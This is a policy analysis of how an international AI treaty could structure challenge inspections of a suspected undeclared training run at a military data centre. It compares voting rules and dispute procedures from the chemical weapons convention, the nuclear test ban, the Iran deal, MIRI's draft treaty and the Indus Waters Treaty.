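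The list of permitted measures also includes covering computers, logging them off and switching off devices that display data. These measures hinder inspectors little at a chemical plant, where they have come to look at tanks and pipes, but in the defence hall the computers are the only thing worth inspecting. If negotiators copied this list word for word, the home country would be entitled to cover every rack and turn off every screen.

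An inspected state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the concern by other means and to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. For the hall, the home country might offer power records, sealed logs of the chips' workload, or an interview with the engineers.

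Another of the listed measures, random selective access, could work well in a data centre. The inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms, and the state opens only those. Suppose that the 30,000 chips sit in 400 racks and the inspectors may choose 20 to examine. If half the racks were working on an undeclared training run, the chance of missing all of them would be less than one in a million. If only a tenth were involved, the inspectors would still have about an 88% chance of finding one, and a run that small would need more than two and a half years to reach the treaty's threshold. The state would expose only 5% of its racks. All of this assumes that inspectors can tell what a rack has been computing, which is much harder than choosing the racks.

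The home country could also refuse to open the building. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* confirms that a state may deny access to buildings inside the perimeter if it has a legitimate security reason, and that it doesn't have to tell anyone the reason. The convention doesn't define "sensitive installation", so a government can interpret the term broadly. It may not use national security to conceal a violation, but inspectors can hardly check that without seeing what the government is hiding. British officials who had run trial inspections of their own government's sites concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, but this was advice that governments didn't have to follow.

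The CWC does not really appoint anyone to decide whether a security claim is justified. The council decides whether the inspectors come, and the inspected state largely decides what they see. But the procedure makes the claim less useful to a cheat. Under a self-judging exemption, the home country could end the matter by saying that the hall was secret. Under a CWC-style procedure, it would have to say so to inspectors who had already arrived and give them some other evidence, knowing that they would report how much it had cooperated.

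### Reports and review

The inspectors have 84 consecutive hours on site unless the inspected state agrees to more. The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and the inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. That state can ask the secretariat to keep confidential material from circulating, but the secretariat decides whether to do so. The final report is due within 30 days, and every party to the convention receives it.

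The report must give the team's factual findings and assess the access and cooperation the team received. A report on the defence hall might state that inspectors examined 20 racks and three months of power records, found no sign of a large training run, and could not enter a storage room. Other governments would learn what the home country had shown, which is considerably more than they would learn from a flat refusal.

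The council reviews the report, which is not itself a finding of guilt, and addresses any concerns about whether the inspected state broke the convention, whether the request fell within the convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, some developing countries wanted an international body to decide whether a violation had occurred, while the United States and others wanted each state to judge for itself. The wording was a compromise, and the American government reads "address" as not including a power to decide. The council can ask a state to correct the problem by a deadline, recommend that the full conference of parties restrict that state's rights, or, in grave and urgent cases, take the matter to the United Nations.

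Washington wanted foreign inspectors to arrive almost automatically but did not want foreign governments to issue a verdict. A great power negotiating an AI treaty might well feel the same. Its rival would have the inspectors' report and could decide for itself whether to stay in the treaty. This suits two strong states that can each respond to a violation on their own. It gives much less to a small country, which could read the same report but have no means of acting on it.

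### Why the drafters wanted it to be automatic

The convention's negotiators began with a more demanding form of challenge inspection. The U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection*, written before the negotiations ended, traces the procedure to a 1984 American draft that called for unimpeded access to any location or facility a government controlled. People came to associate the draft with the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal". It would have opened far more buildings in a country where the state owned most of the industry than in the United States. The later text covered both military and civilian sites. Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*, written while advising the British delegation, recalled that challenge inspections began as "rather dramatic measures of last resort".

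American officials had doubted from the beginning that the United States could accept unimpeded access, and the negotiators gradually softened the requirement. The Federation of American Scientists' *CWC timeline* records a joint proposal on challenge inspections by the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan in July 1991, and an Australian draft of the whole treaty in March 1992 that offered compromises on the remaining disputes. Critics in Washington thought the result gave away too much. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, criticized the United States for dropping its demand for stringent "any time, anywhere" inspections, but acknowledged that this helped speed up the talks.

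Some developing countries feared that inspections would be abused and wanted the council to decide whether each one should take place. The United States and others wanted inspections to proceed automatically. The negotiators compromised by giving the council a vote, but the *Article-by-Article Analysis* observes that the 12-hour limit and the three-quarters majority could make an inspection difficult to stop. Under the treaty, the council's deliberations also may not delay the inspectors.

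The arguments for making challenge inspections automatic apply to AI as well. Tucker describes these inspections as a "safety net" to detect, and thereby deter, secret work at undeclared sites, which routine inspectors do not visit. They can only deter a government that expects them to happen. A government that believed it could find enough allies on the council to block an inspection would worry less about what inspectors might find.

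The red-light rule also requires the state that wants to stop an inspection to persuade the council. The rival doesn't have to convince a majority of governments that its suspicion is correct, so it has less need to show them intelligence that might expose a source. In the workshop that Tucker describes, the evidence against the imaginary country consisted of a doctor's conversation with a factory worker, an intercepted telephone call and infrared pictures of unusual activity at night. None of it proved that the plant was making nerve agent, but it gave a reason to inspect, which is enough under the red-light rule.

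The other argument for this rule is speed. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes how a state can delay inspectors. In November 2016 the council ordered twice-yearly inspections of a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus. These were special inspections for Syria, not challenge inspections. The secretariat told the Syrian government on 19 January 2017 that a team would come ten days later. Two days before the team was due to deploy, Syria asked for a postponement because of security concerns, and it did not let the inspectors in until 25 February. Even then they did not see every area.

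Syria was in the middle of a civil war, so the concerns may have been real. But the government had more than five weeks to move or hide evidence, and Greengarden suspects it might have done so. A challenge inspection would have brought a team to the perimeter within 48 hours of the notice. That comparison makes the rule look a little better than it is, because no government has ever had to obey the 48-hour deadline, and one willing to stall the Barzah team could have tried to stall this one too.

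### Inspection as harassment

If 11 governments can keep almost any request from being blocked, a hostile state with enough allies can use inspections to harass a rival. It could disrupt the rival's work, make the rival look guilty, or try to learn something from an inspection of its laboratory. The convention limits routine inspections at many industrial sites to two a year, but sets no such limit on challenge inspections. A team can be in the country for eight days, from landing to the end of its work, so one request a month could keep foreign inspectors there for up to 96 days a year.

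Governments took this worry seriously, and it persisted after the treaty took effect. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, complained that some parties were describing the procedure as an abuse of political power. Their memory of the inspections in Iraq almost certainly did not reassure them.

The treaty's protections begin with the request, which must stay within the scope of the convention, avoid unfounded accusations and specify a violation. The last requirement rules out the vaguest complaints. The council's vote comes next, but it offers weak protection because members have half a day to decide and may not have seen the requesting state's best evidence. They can recognise an absurd request but not a plausible one made in bad faith.

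The limits on the inspectors' conduct probably do more to prevent abuse. The team must use the least intrusive effective methods, collect only facts related to the suspected violation, and discard anything irrelevant. Monitoring the exits must not unreasonably disrupt the site's normal work. Managed access also protects against harassment, because a state that can cover its secrets has less to lose from a malicious inspection. The negotiators gave the inspected state an explicit right to demonstrate its compliance, so an innocent government can use the inspection to clear its name in front of every other party. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* attributes this right to developing countries' fears of abuse.

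The last step is to consider penalties. If the council finds that a state abused its right to request an inspection, it must examine whether that state should pay some of the cost, but it does not have to charge the state. The council can also treat abuse like other breaches of the convention and ask the state to correct its behaviour. If the state does not comply, the conference can restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty on the council's recommendation. But council decisions of this kind ordinarily need 28 votes, so 14 members could block them to protect an ally.

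The financial penalty would be trivial for a major power, since thirty inspectors for a week or so cost very little next to a large data centre. A government that hoped to embarrass its main competitor would gladly pay it. Having its own right to request inspections suspended would hurt more, as would a retaliatory request to inspect one of its own defence halls. But both would deter only a government that wanted the treaty to keep working, not one that had already decided to wreck it.

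An AI treaty could add an annual quota that let each party use, say, three challenge inspections against any one rival. This would limit harassment directly, without asking a council to guess at anyone's motives. But it would also bring back the argument over how many inspections to allow, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to settle in 1963, and a government planning a forbidden training run could wait until its rival had used up the year's inspections. If the run took 96 days and the quota reset each January, a rival that had used all three by September would leave the government just enough time to finish.

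## The case for requiring a council vote before inspectors enter

A treaty can also discourage harassment with a green-light rule, which requires the requesting state to win a council vote before any inspector travels. This changes the outcome when many governments would rather not take sides. Suppose a third of the council supports an inspection, a third opposes it and the rest abstain. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, the inspection would go ahead, because blocking it takes three quarters of the council. If it needed a majority in favour, it would not.

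### Why make the accuser win a vote

A vote filters out weak accusations, because the rival would have to explain to other governments why it suspects the defence hall, and the home country could answer before anyone decided. But a vote tests whether an accusation is convincing, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. The rival can show anyone the gap of 30,000 chips in the records, but if its other evidence comes from an informant, it might have to expose that person or make a weaker case. Some honest accusations would therefore fail along with the spiteful ones.

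Council approval also gives an inspection political weight. A government that turns away inspectors sent at a rival's request can call the dispute a quarrel between two countries. If thirty governments have voted for the inspection, it is defying all of them, probably including some of its trading partners. A failed vote would carry weight too, because the home country could announce that the council had cleared it, although nobody had looked inside.

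Powerful states may refuse to join the treaty without a council vote, and this is probably the argument that matters most to negotiators. A government that won't let its rival send inspectors at will might accept them if it first had a chance to rally its allies against an inspection. This advantage is real but slightly uncomfortable, since the rule appeals to powerful states partly because they expect to win the votes.

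### Thirty votes for a nuclear test inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, lets any party request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must vote for it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, so nobody has used this procedure.

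The treaty requires a request for inspection to rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, on technical information that a state has lawfully collected with its own satellites and sensors, or on both. An informant's word would not be enough by itself. The network monitors for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and samples for radioactive material. Every party can see its data, so a requesting state can often make its case without revealing a secret source.

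An AI treaty would need something similar before a green-light rule was fair to the accusing state. Chip inventories and usage records held by the secretariat could work. A satellite image of a cooling plant would work less well, because the council would have to trust the government that supplied it.

The Director-General has six hours to pass a request to the accused state and must immediately ask it for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The council receives the explanation and any relevant monitoring data, and must vote within 96 hours of the request. If it approves, inspectors must arrive in the country within six days of the request; otherwise, all preparations stop. The requesting and accused states may take part in the council's discussion but may not vote, so the accused state would hear the case against it before inspectors came.

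Approval takes 30 votes, slightly fewer than the 34 the council needs for most decisions of substance and more than the 26 that make a simple majority. If both states have seats, 49 members can vote, and 20 of them can block the inspection by opposing it, abstaining or staying away. The seats are spread across six regions, and the three largest groups hold 10, 10 and 9, or 29 in total, so every approval needs support from at least four regions. No single alliance could send inspectors into the defence hall, so an approval would be hard to dismiss as one bloc's campaign. The same rule would make it hard to win approval in a dispute that most of the world preferred to avoid.

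The council's membership rules give powerful states some protection. Each region must fill at least a third of its seats on the basis of nuclear capabilities and related criteria, so a major nuclear power could expect to sit on the council much of the time. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) recounts that the five recognised nuclear powers made deals with each other on important parts of verification in 1996, while non-aligned countries tried to influence the preamble. So the states with the most to hide helped write the inspection rules, though this doesn't show that they would have rejected the treaty without the 30-vote requirement. The requirement has also not been enough to bring the treaty into force.

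The voting rule changes after the inspectors arrive. They report to the council within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it. But if the inspectors want to drill, or to stay beyond the normal 60 days, they need a majority in favour. An AI treaty could also divide an inspection into stages. The council might first approve readings of the defence hall's power use and network traffic, then vote again before anyone examined the racks. Hesitant governments would find the first vote easier to support. However, waiting for the second vote would do more damage than in a nuclear case, because an operator can delete a training log much faster than a country can remove the traces of an underground explosion.

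A council vote to allow the inspection would not settle the security claim, because the inspected state may still restrict access on site, much as under the chemical convention. Afterwards, the council reviews what the inspectors gathered and decides whether further action is needed, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026).

### Twenty-four days in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six other countries and the European Union, by contrast, called for a vote only if Iran and the inspectors could not agree. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, could ask to visit a suspicious undeclared site without anyone's approval. The procedure was for disagreements between a state and an inspectorate about a particular building, which are similar to the dispute over the defence hall.

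Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* describes a 24-day timetable. Iran and the agency had 14 days from the request for access to reach an agreement. A Joint Commission of the deal's participants then had 7 days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had 3 more days to do it. Under *Annex 4 Joint Commission*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), the commission had to meet within three days when a participant asked for consultations on access.

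The commission had eight members: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the European Union, Russia, China and Iran. Five votes were enough for a decision, so Iran could vote on inspections of its own sites but could not block them, even with Russian and Chinese support. NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, from an Iranian American advocacy group, noted that the Americans and Europeans would have a majority of five to three if they voted together.

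If Russia and China sided with Iran, a single Western abstention would have prevented that majority. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the four remaining Western members could no longer reach five votes by themselves. A treaty is fragile if its voting rule depends on one country staying in, and negotiators who design an AI council around today's alliances should probably expect the same problem.

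Winning the vote did not guarantee entry. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* notes that the commission could choose a solution other than access, although Iran would have to carry out whatever it decided. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) pointed to softer wording in the deal, under which the commission would "advise" on the "necessary means" of answering the agency's request. This flexibility could be useful in an AI treaty, because some governments that would not vote to send foreigners into a defence hall might vote to make the home country hand over sealed workload records. A council that had to choose between ordering entry and doing nothing would lose their support. The danger is that the council settles for a remedy that does not tell inspectors what they need to know.

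The 24 days were also only part of the timetable. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* points out that the agency first had to ask Iran for an explanation, with no time limit, and Iran could prolong this stage by questioning the intelligence behind the request. If the access procedure failed, a participant could start a separate dispute process, in which the commission would have 15 days to resolve the matter. The parties could then ask for 15 days of talks between foreign ministers, or for a non-binding opinion from an advisory board, also within 15 days. Together with the 24 days, these stages take between 54 and 69 days, so the headline figure of 78 must include other steps.

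A further weakness was that only the IAEA could start the access procedure. INSS, an Israeli security institute, argued that a government seeking an inspection would need leverage over the IAEA, Iran and the other powers, since any of them could derail the inspection. A country with its own good intelligence would have had to convince the IAEA before it could try to convince the commission.

NIAC, which supported the procedure, argued that no other international instrument gave the agency a comparable way to force access to suspicious sites. That is a reasonable defence of a 24-day limit when the alternative is a dispute with no deadline. The limit is less reassuring for the defence hall, where an undeclared training run would take about 96 days and the rival might not notice it until most of that time had passed.

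### MIRI's two drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is the fullest attempt so far to write these rules for AI. It has two versions, with very different voting rules. One, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The treaty's drafters describe it as an illustration and admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". The other version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the institute's technical governance team.

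Both versions prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the hypothetical case. They also require countries to keep every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a declared facility, under continuous monitoring. The defence hall, with 30,000 chips, would be far above this chip threshold.

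If the rival became suspicious, it could use the procedure in Article XI, which is almost the same in both versions. It would notify the home country, the council and the Director-General. The home country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the rival could ask the council to help resolve it, and the council could hold closed technical sessions or collect more documents. The rival could also request a challenge inspection.

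Article X governs challenge inspections. A request needs "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, and the council can ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. If the council approves an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a treaty party may watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. The chemical convention does not let inspectors search people. The requesting state and the inspected state must both approve the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the treaty. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

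Some of these provisions would be easy to obstruct. The 24 hours begin when the council calls for an inspection, but neither version sets a deadline for the council to decide. The test-ban treaty gives its council four days. The home country might also agree to an inspection and then reject every inspector. Both versions call for lists of approved inspectors, which would help, but unlike the chemical convention, neither removes a state's right to object to inspectors once a request has been made.

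Even prompt access would often be too late to interrupt a violation. At the rate assumed earlier, the defence hall would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 23 hours, which is less time than the home country has to admit inspectors. Challenge inspectors would therefore mostly search for traces of a finished run, or for undeclared chips. The drafts depend on continuous monitoring to detect a run in progress.

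### Sensitive facilities

Neither version lets a government remove a data centre from the treaty by calling it secret. Under the website's Article VII(5), the new treaty organisation would adapt its methods to each site, depending on how likely the site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. The paper adds that more sensitive facilities might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security for those who enter.

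Scher and colleagues recognise that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres, but insist that someone would still have to verify that those sites were not doing dangerous AI work. They also worry that countries may think it unfair to treat sites differently.

The organisation's technical staff, rather than the state, would decide how to monitor the hall. They would also have a powerful sanction, because Article VII(3) requires the chips to be switched off if the available methods cannot give enough assurance that they are not being used for something prohibited. Inspectors or other approved methods must then confirm that the chips stay off. A home country that closed the defence hall to every useful form of checking could keep its secrets but would lose the use of 30,000 chips. This is a better incentive than most arms control treaties offer, because the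 state that wants secrecy bears the loss.

The sanction is much weaker in the paper's version, where every council member can veto the technical staff's decisions. If the home country had a seat, it could reject an intrusive monitoring plan and probably an order to switch off its chips. The rival could reject a plan it thought too lenient. The draft has no rule for what happens in the hall while the two governments disagree.

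### Who could block an inspection of the defence hall

The website's council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each has one vote, and a challenge inspection needs a majority. Nothing in Article III or Article X prevents the inspected state from voting. The paper's council begins with only the United States and China, though it may admit more members. "All proactive Executive Council decisions" need consensus, and Article X specifically requires it for challenge inspections. No clause in the paper's version excludes the inspected state either.

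The table applies each rule to the defence hall, assuming that the home country and its rival both belong to the deciding body. The last column leaves both out.

| Rule | Can the home country vote? | What decides the matter | Other governments it needs to block entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | 31 of 41 votes stop the inspection | 31 of 39 |
| Test-ban treaty | No | 30 of 51 votes approve it | 20 of 49 |
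| Iran deal | Yes | 5 of 8 votes settle what the state must do | 3 of 6 |
| MIRI draft, website | Yes | 8 of 15 votes approve it | 7 of 13 |
| MIRI draft, paper | Yes | Both members must agree | None |

Under the chemical convention, the 31 governments must vote to keep the inspectors out. In the next three rows, the home country's friends only have to withhold their support, which is a much smaller favour to ask.

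The size of the majority needed to approve an inspection matters more than whether the inspected state can vote. Under the website's rule, the inspected state can vote, but it would need the support of just over half of the other governments to block an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, it cannot vote but would need only about two fifths.

The website's rule would leave the outcome to the ten elected members. If the hall were in China and the United States requested the inspection, the American, British and French votes would provide three of the eight needed, so they would need five elected members to join them. If the hall were in the United States, China and Russia would need six. Neither side could count on winning, which is roughly what one would want from an impartial council but also gives the United States and China a good reason to refuse the arrangement.

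The website's wording is also somewhat ambiguous. Article X refers to a majority "of the Executive Council", which suggests eight votes. But Article III sets the quorum at two thirds, or ten members, and elsewhere simply requires a majority. A government that wanted the inspection could argue that six votes were enough if ten members were present. Negotiators of a real treaty would have to settle this before the first dispute.

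### A veto over one's own inspection

Requiring consensus lets a council member veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the paper's rules, the United States and China could each stop any challenge inspection on their own territory, and together they could order one almost anywhere else. The two countries most able to build dangerous AI would therefore keep a power that the draft denies to everyone outside the council. For challenge inspections of its own sites, a council member would in effect still be under the self-judging rule, although it would have to refuse in front of the other members.

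Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making should reflect geopolitical realities, since no agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that a small council can respond faster. Under their proposal, Washington and Beijing would also each run an independent verification effort and receive everything the technical staff collected, unfiltered. Any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If the home country vetoed an inspection of the defence hall, the veto would still protect a hidden run, but the rival's inspectors could withhold approval for the home country's other training runs until it relented.

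Barring the inspected state from voting does not work on a council of two. If only that state has to abstain, the rival approves its own request. If both have to abstain, as in the test-ban treaty, nobody is left to decide. A council can judge a dispute between the United States and China only if other governments sit on it, and under the paper's proposal each new member would also have a veto. If Britain and Russia joined, either could block an inspection to protect a friendly country. Negotiators who wanted to keep a small council would have to stop requiring consensus for inspections or send these disputes to someone else.

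Article XII makes the veto more dangerous. It lets a party take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is developing, or is about to develop, artificial superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions can include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and launching military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a state should try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies. Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the rival would not have to prove what the defence hall's operators intended.

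The council reviews such an attack only afterwards, so under the paper's rules the rival could bomb the hall without anyone's consent but would need the home country's consent to inspect it. If the council's finding that an attack was unjustified also counts as a "proactive" decision, the attacker could veto that finding as well.

Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act. They also argue that describing the use of force openly strengthens deterrence and lets the agreement limit that force. The threat of force might persuade the home country not to use its veto. But a government with a secret unrelated to any violation could still refuse, as Iraq did, and its rival might again take the refusal as evidence of guilt. The consensus rule would then have blocked an inspection that could have shown the hall was complying.

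## The case for technical panels and automatic triggers

Council members' votes depend partly on their alliances, and a council made up of two rivals cannot settle a dispute between them. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by assigning a small, neutral panel of experts, accepted by both governments, to determine what the chips in the defence hall had done. Governments would still decide whether the hall deserved protection and how to respond to a violation.

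### A question narrow enough to answer

American and Chinese engineers could reach similar estimates of how much computation a data hall had done from the same power readings and workload logs, even if their governments would never agree on whether the defence ministry needed it. A government that lost a council vote could blame the other side's allies, but it would find a calculation harder to dismiss, particularly if an expert it had accepted had signed it.

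Asking the panel a narrow question also protects secrets. The panel would need to know how many operations the chips performed and whether they were training a model, but not what the model was for, so it would not have to read the defence contract.

The treaty should fix the form of the question in advance. For the hall, it might be whether the chips carried out an undeclared training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations between two given dates. The panel would answer yes, no, or that it could not tell. Without the third option, experts might have to treat a lack of evidence as proof of compliance. The rival should not be able to choose the number of operations, because if it could ask about 10<sup>26</sup>, then half as many, then a quarter, it could work out roughly how big the ministry's training runs are from a few yes-or-no answers.

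Even a narrow question can depend on a legal one. Suppose the developer trains a model for 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, saves it, and a month later trains the saved model for another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A panel could measure both stages, but the treaty's definition of a run determines whether they count as one forbidden run or two permitted ones. If negotiators leave that definition vague, the panel will be making policy, and the government it rules against will have good reason to complain.

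### Choosing the experts and limiting what they report

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that a country with leading AI laboratories makes a poor verifier, because it could be lenient with its own laboratories or use an inspection to study a rival's methods. Australia has no such laboratories and therefore less reason to cheat. The article concedes that Beijing would be unlikely to see Australia as neutral, because Australia is allied with the United States. A panel could include experts from several countries that have no leading AI laboratories and have different allies.

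Either government could block a panel by rejecting every name, so the treaty needs a way to appoint one without their agreement. It could set up a standing list of, say, 30 experts. Each government would strike out the names it could not accept when the list was first circulated, and an outside body would pick three or five of the rest when a dispute arose. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles objections to inspectors in much the same way.

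Clearing the experts to see secrets is harder. Governments seldom let foreigners into their most sensitive sites, and if vetting starts only after a dispute has begun, the security service can take as long as it likes. Vetting everyone on the list beforehand would prevent that delay. The country hosting the facility could also require the experts to work on site, use its computers and leave their notes behind. It could delete secrets from the panel's written reasons, but it could not change the panel's decision.

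The rival would then receive a finding of a few words, a description of what the panel had been able to see, and reasons with gaps. It would have to trust experts whose work it could not check, so the choice of experts matters more than it would for a court that published its full reasoning.

The treaty must also specify whether the panel's answer is binding. The advisory board in the Iran deal could give only a non-binding opinion. The neutral expert in a long dispute between India and Pakistan has more authority, and that case is the best available test of the idea.

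### An engineer and a court on the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 reserves most of the water of three western rivers for Pakistan but lets India build hydroelectric plants on them, within limits on their design. Disagreements can go to a neutral expert, who is an engineer, or to a court of arbitration made up of lawyers and engineers. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court to consider two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle, and within weeks India asked for a neutral expert. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which acts as the court's secretariat, describes India's questions as "essentially identical" to some of Pakistan's in *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025).

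The World Bank, which handles appointments under the treaty, put both requests on hold that December because it feared "contradictory outcomes" that might endanger the treaty (World Bank, 2016). Five years of talks produced no solution. Kitco's *World Bank resumed parallel proceedings on concern over Indus Water Treaty* (2023) reports that the bank let both proceedings go ahead in 2022 because it had concluded that the deadlock was itself a risk. The Government of India called this "an egregious mistake" and suggested that it cast doubt on the bank's impartiality, which drew the appointing body into the dispute.

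An AI panel could copy most of the procedure used in this case. The expert, Michel Lino, took it up in October 2022. Pakistan had refused to help choose him, according to the American Society of International Law, but a default procedure allowed the appointment anyway, and Pakistan later took part. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026) recounts that he spent nine days at the two plants in June 2024, after his assistant and two engineers from each country had prepared the visit together. When he wanted three specialists to model the plants on computers in 2026, he sent both governments the specialists' CVs and draft instructions for comment, according to a document from the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026).

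Lino could not stop the construction he was judging. Pakistan asked him to seek India's promise not to pour concrete for part of the Ratle dam until after a second site visit. In April 2025 he replied that his authority covered only his own proceedings. He warned that India might finish the disputed parts before he ruled and then have to modify them. He also noted India's assurance that it understood his decision would be binding.

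Six weeks later India told Lino that it was suspending the treaty, a step it had announced after an attack in Kashmir, and asked him to halt the case. He refused, writing that a halt would give one party the power "unilaterally to decide when the proceedings are to stop and resume". India withdrew, and he continued without it.

In August 2025 the court, which India had boycotted from the start, tried to divide authority between itself and the experts. It held that an expert's decisions on matters within his competence bind both countries and the court, but only for the plant in question, while the court's interpretations of the treaty bind later experts. An AI treaty could sensibly adopt this division from the outset. A panel's finding about the defence hall would be final for that hall, and a legal body would decide what counts as a training run.

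In August 2026 the court ruled that the treaty remained in force and ordered the pause in construction that Lino had no power to impose. India may not build Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's decision. That decision is expected by July 2027, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that India must also disclose changes to its building schedule, and that the court refused two of Pakistan's other requests. India replied that the ruling would have no effect on its projects.

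Some of this trouble comes from a bad relationship that no procedure could repair, but the treaty's design made it worse by letting each government start the proceeding it preferred. India still holds that technical questions should go to the expert first and that the court was "illegally constituted", according to The Free Press Journal's *India rejects Hague arbitration award, insists Indus Waters Treaty remains suspended* (2026). An AI treaty with both a panel and a court would need rules on which goes first and who decides whether a question is technical.

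The expert has also been slow. If Lino rules in July 2027, he will have taken about four years and nine months, long enough for the defence hall to complete 18 training runs of 96 days. Part of the delay came from Pakistan wanting him to identify designs that India could lawfully have used, as well as judge the ones it did use. When it asked for an early ruling on some features of Ratle, he refused because the features depended on each other. A panel with one question about one hall could work much faster, but only if neither government could add questions.

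### Fuel for Australia's submarines

The IAEA is handling a dispute that looks more like the one over the defence hall, because it concerns a permitted military use of something inspectors normally monitor. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Australia from making nuclear weapons but not from running submarines on nuclear power. Under AUKUS, a partnership with Britain and the United States, Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. Inspectors cannot easily check the fuel in a warship on patrol.

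Article 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement deals with such cases. The UK government's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) describes it as the provision that lets states use nuclear material in naval propulsion within the safeguards framework. A state must agree an arrangement with the agency. The IAEA's staff do not decide whether Australia needs submarines. They are discussing matters with Australian officials such as how to divide the sites for nuclear accounting and how to build inspection into new facilities from the start, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna.

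The technical and political questions are separate here on paper, but the governments still disagree about where to divide them. China has repeatedly put the AUKUS submarines on the agenda of the IAEA's board of member states. The partners call this "politically motivated" and argue that it undermines the Director General's independent technical role. They insist that a state may negotiate its safeguards with the agency directly and in confidence. The UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners to the IAEA* (2025) also rejects "intergovernmental discussions" of the subject outside the board's usual channels.

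The partners reasonably argue that technical talks go badly in public, but other governments have a stake in the terms because the next country will want the same ones. In September 2026 South Korea formally told the agency that it wanted to begin its own Article 14 consultations, as The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports.

The three partners first told the Director General about the project in September 2021, according to the IAEA (2024). Five years later, Australia and the agency had still not agreed an arrangement. When they do, it will go to the board for "appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the board could reject the terms. If the members of an AI treaty wanted technical staff to settle the terms for defence sites, it would help to decide before the first case whether a governing board could reject them.

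An AI treaty could use the same approach for the hall. The home country and the technical secretariat would agree in advance how many chips the hall could hold, what records it would keep and how someone would check them. The rival would then have agreed checks to rely on before it became suspicious. The comparison is limited, however, because inspectors can measure nuclear fuel before it goes into a submarine and after it comes out, but a chip looks the same whatever it has been computing. Counting the chips before and after would show only that none had gone missing.

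### Inspections that nobody requests

A panel still has to wait for someone to bring it a dispute. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want to remove that step. They observe that states tend not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. They propose a "challenge right" that belongs to no government, under which an anomaly in computing use would automatically trigger an inspection.

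The evidence comes from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The researchers analysed it during a two-day event in April 2026 and sorted inspectors into three groups: those the parties send to each other, those who work for a new organisation that the treaty creates, and those the parties borrow from an existing organisation. In two-country treaties, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and use inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members use inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. These inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other.

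The figures support a permanent inspectorate for a treaty with many members. They are weaker evidence about who should resolve a dispute, because they cover who inspects rather than who rules on a refusal, and a common arrangement isn't necessarily a successful one. The database has only 99 mechanisms, so 4.9% is a handful of cases at most. An AI treaty might also have many members but depend almost entirely on two of them, in which case the pattern for two-country treaties would be at least as relevant.

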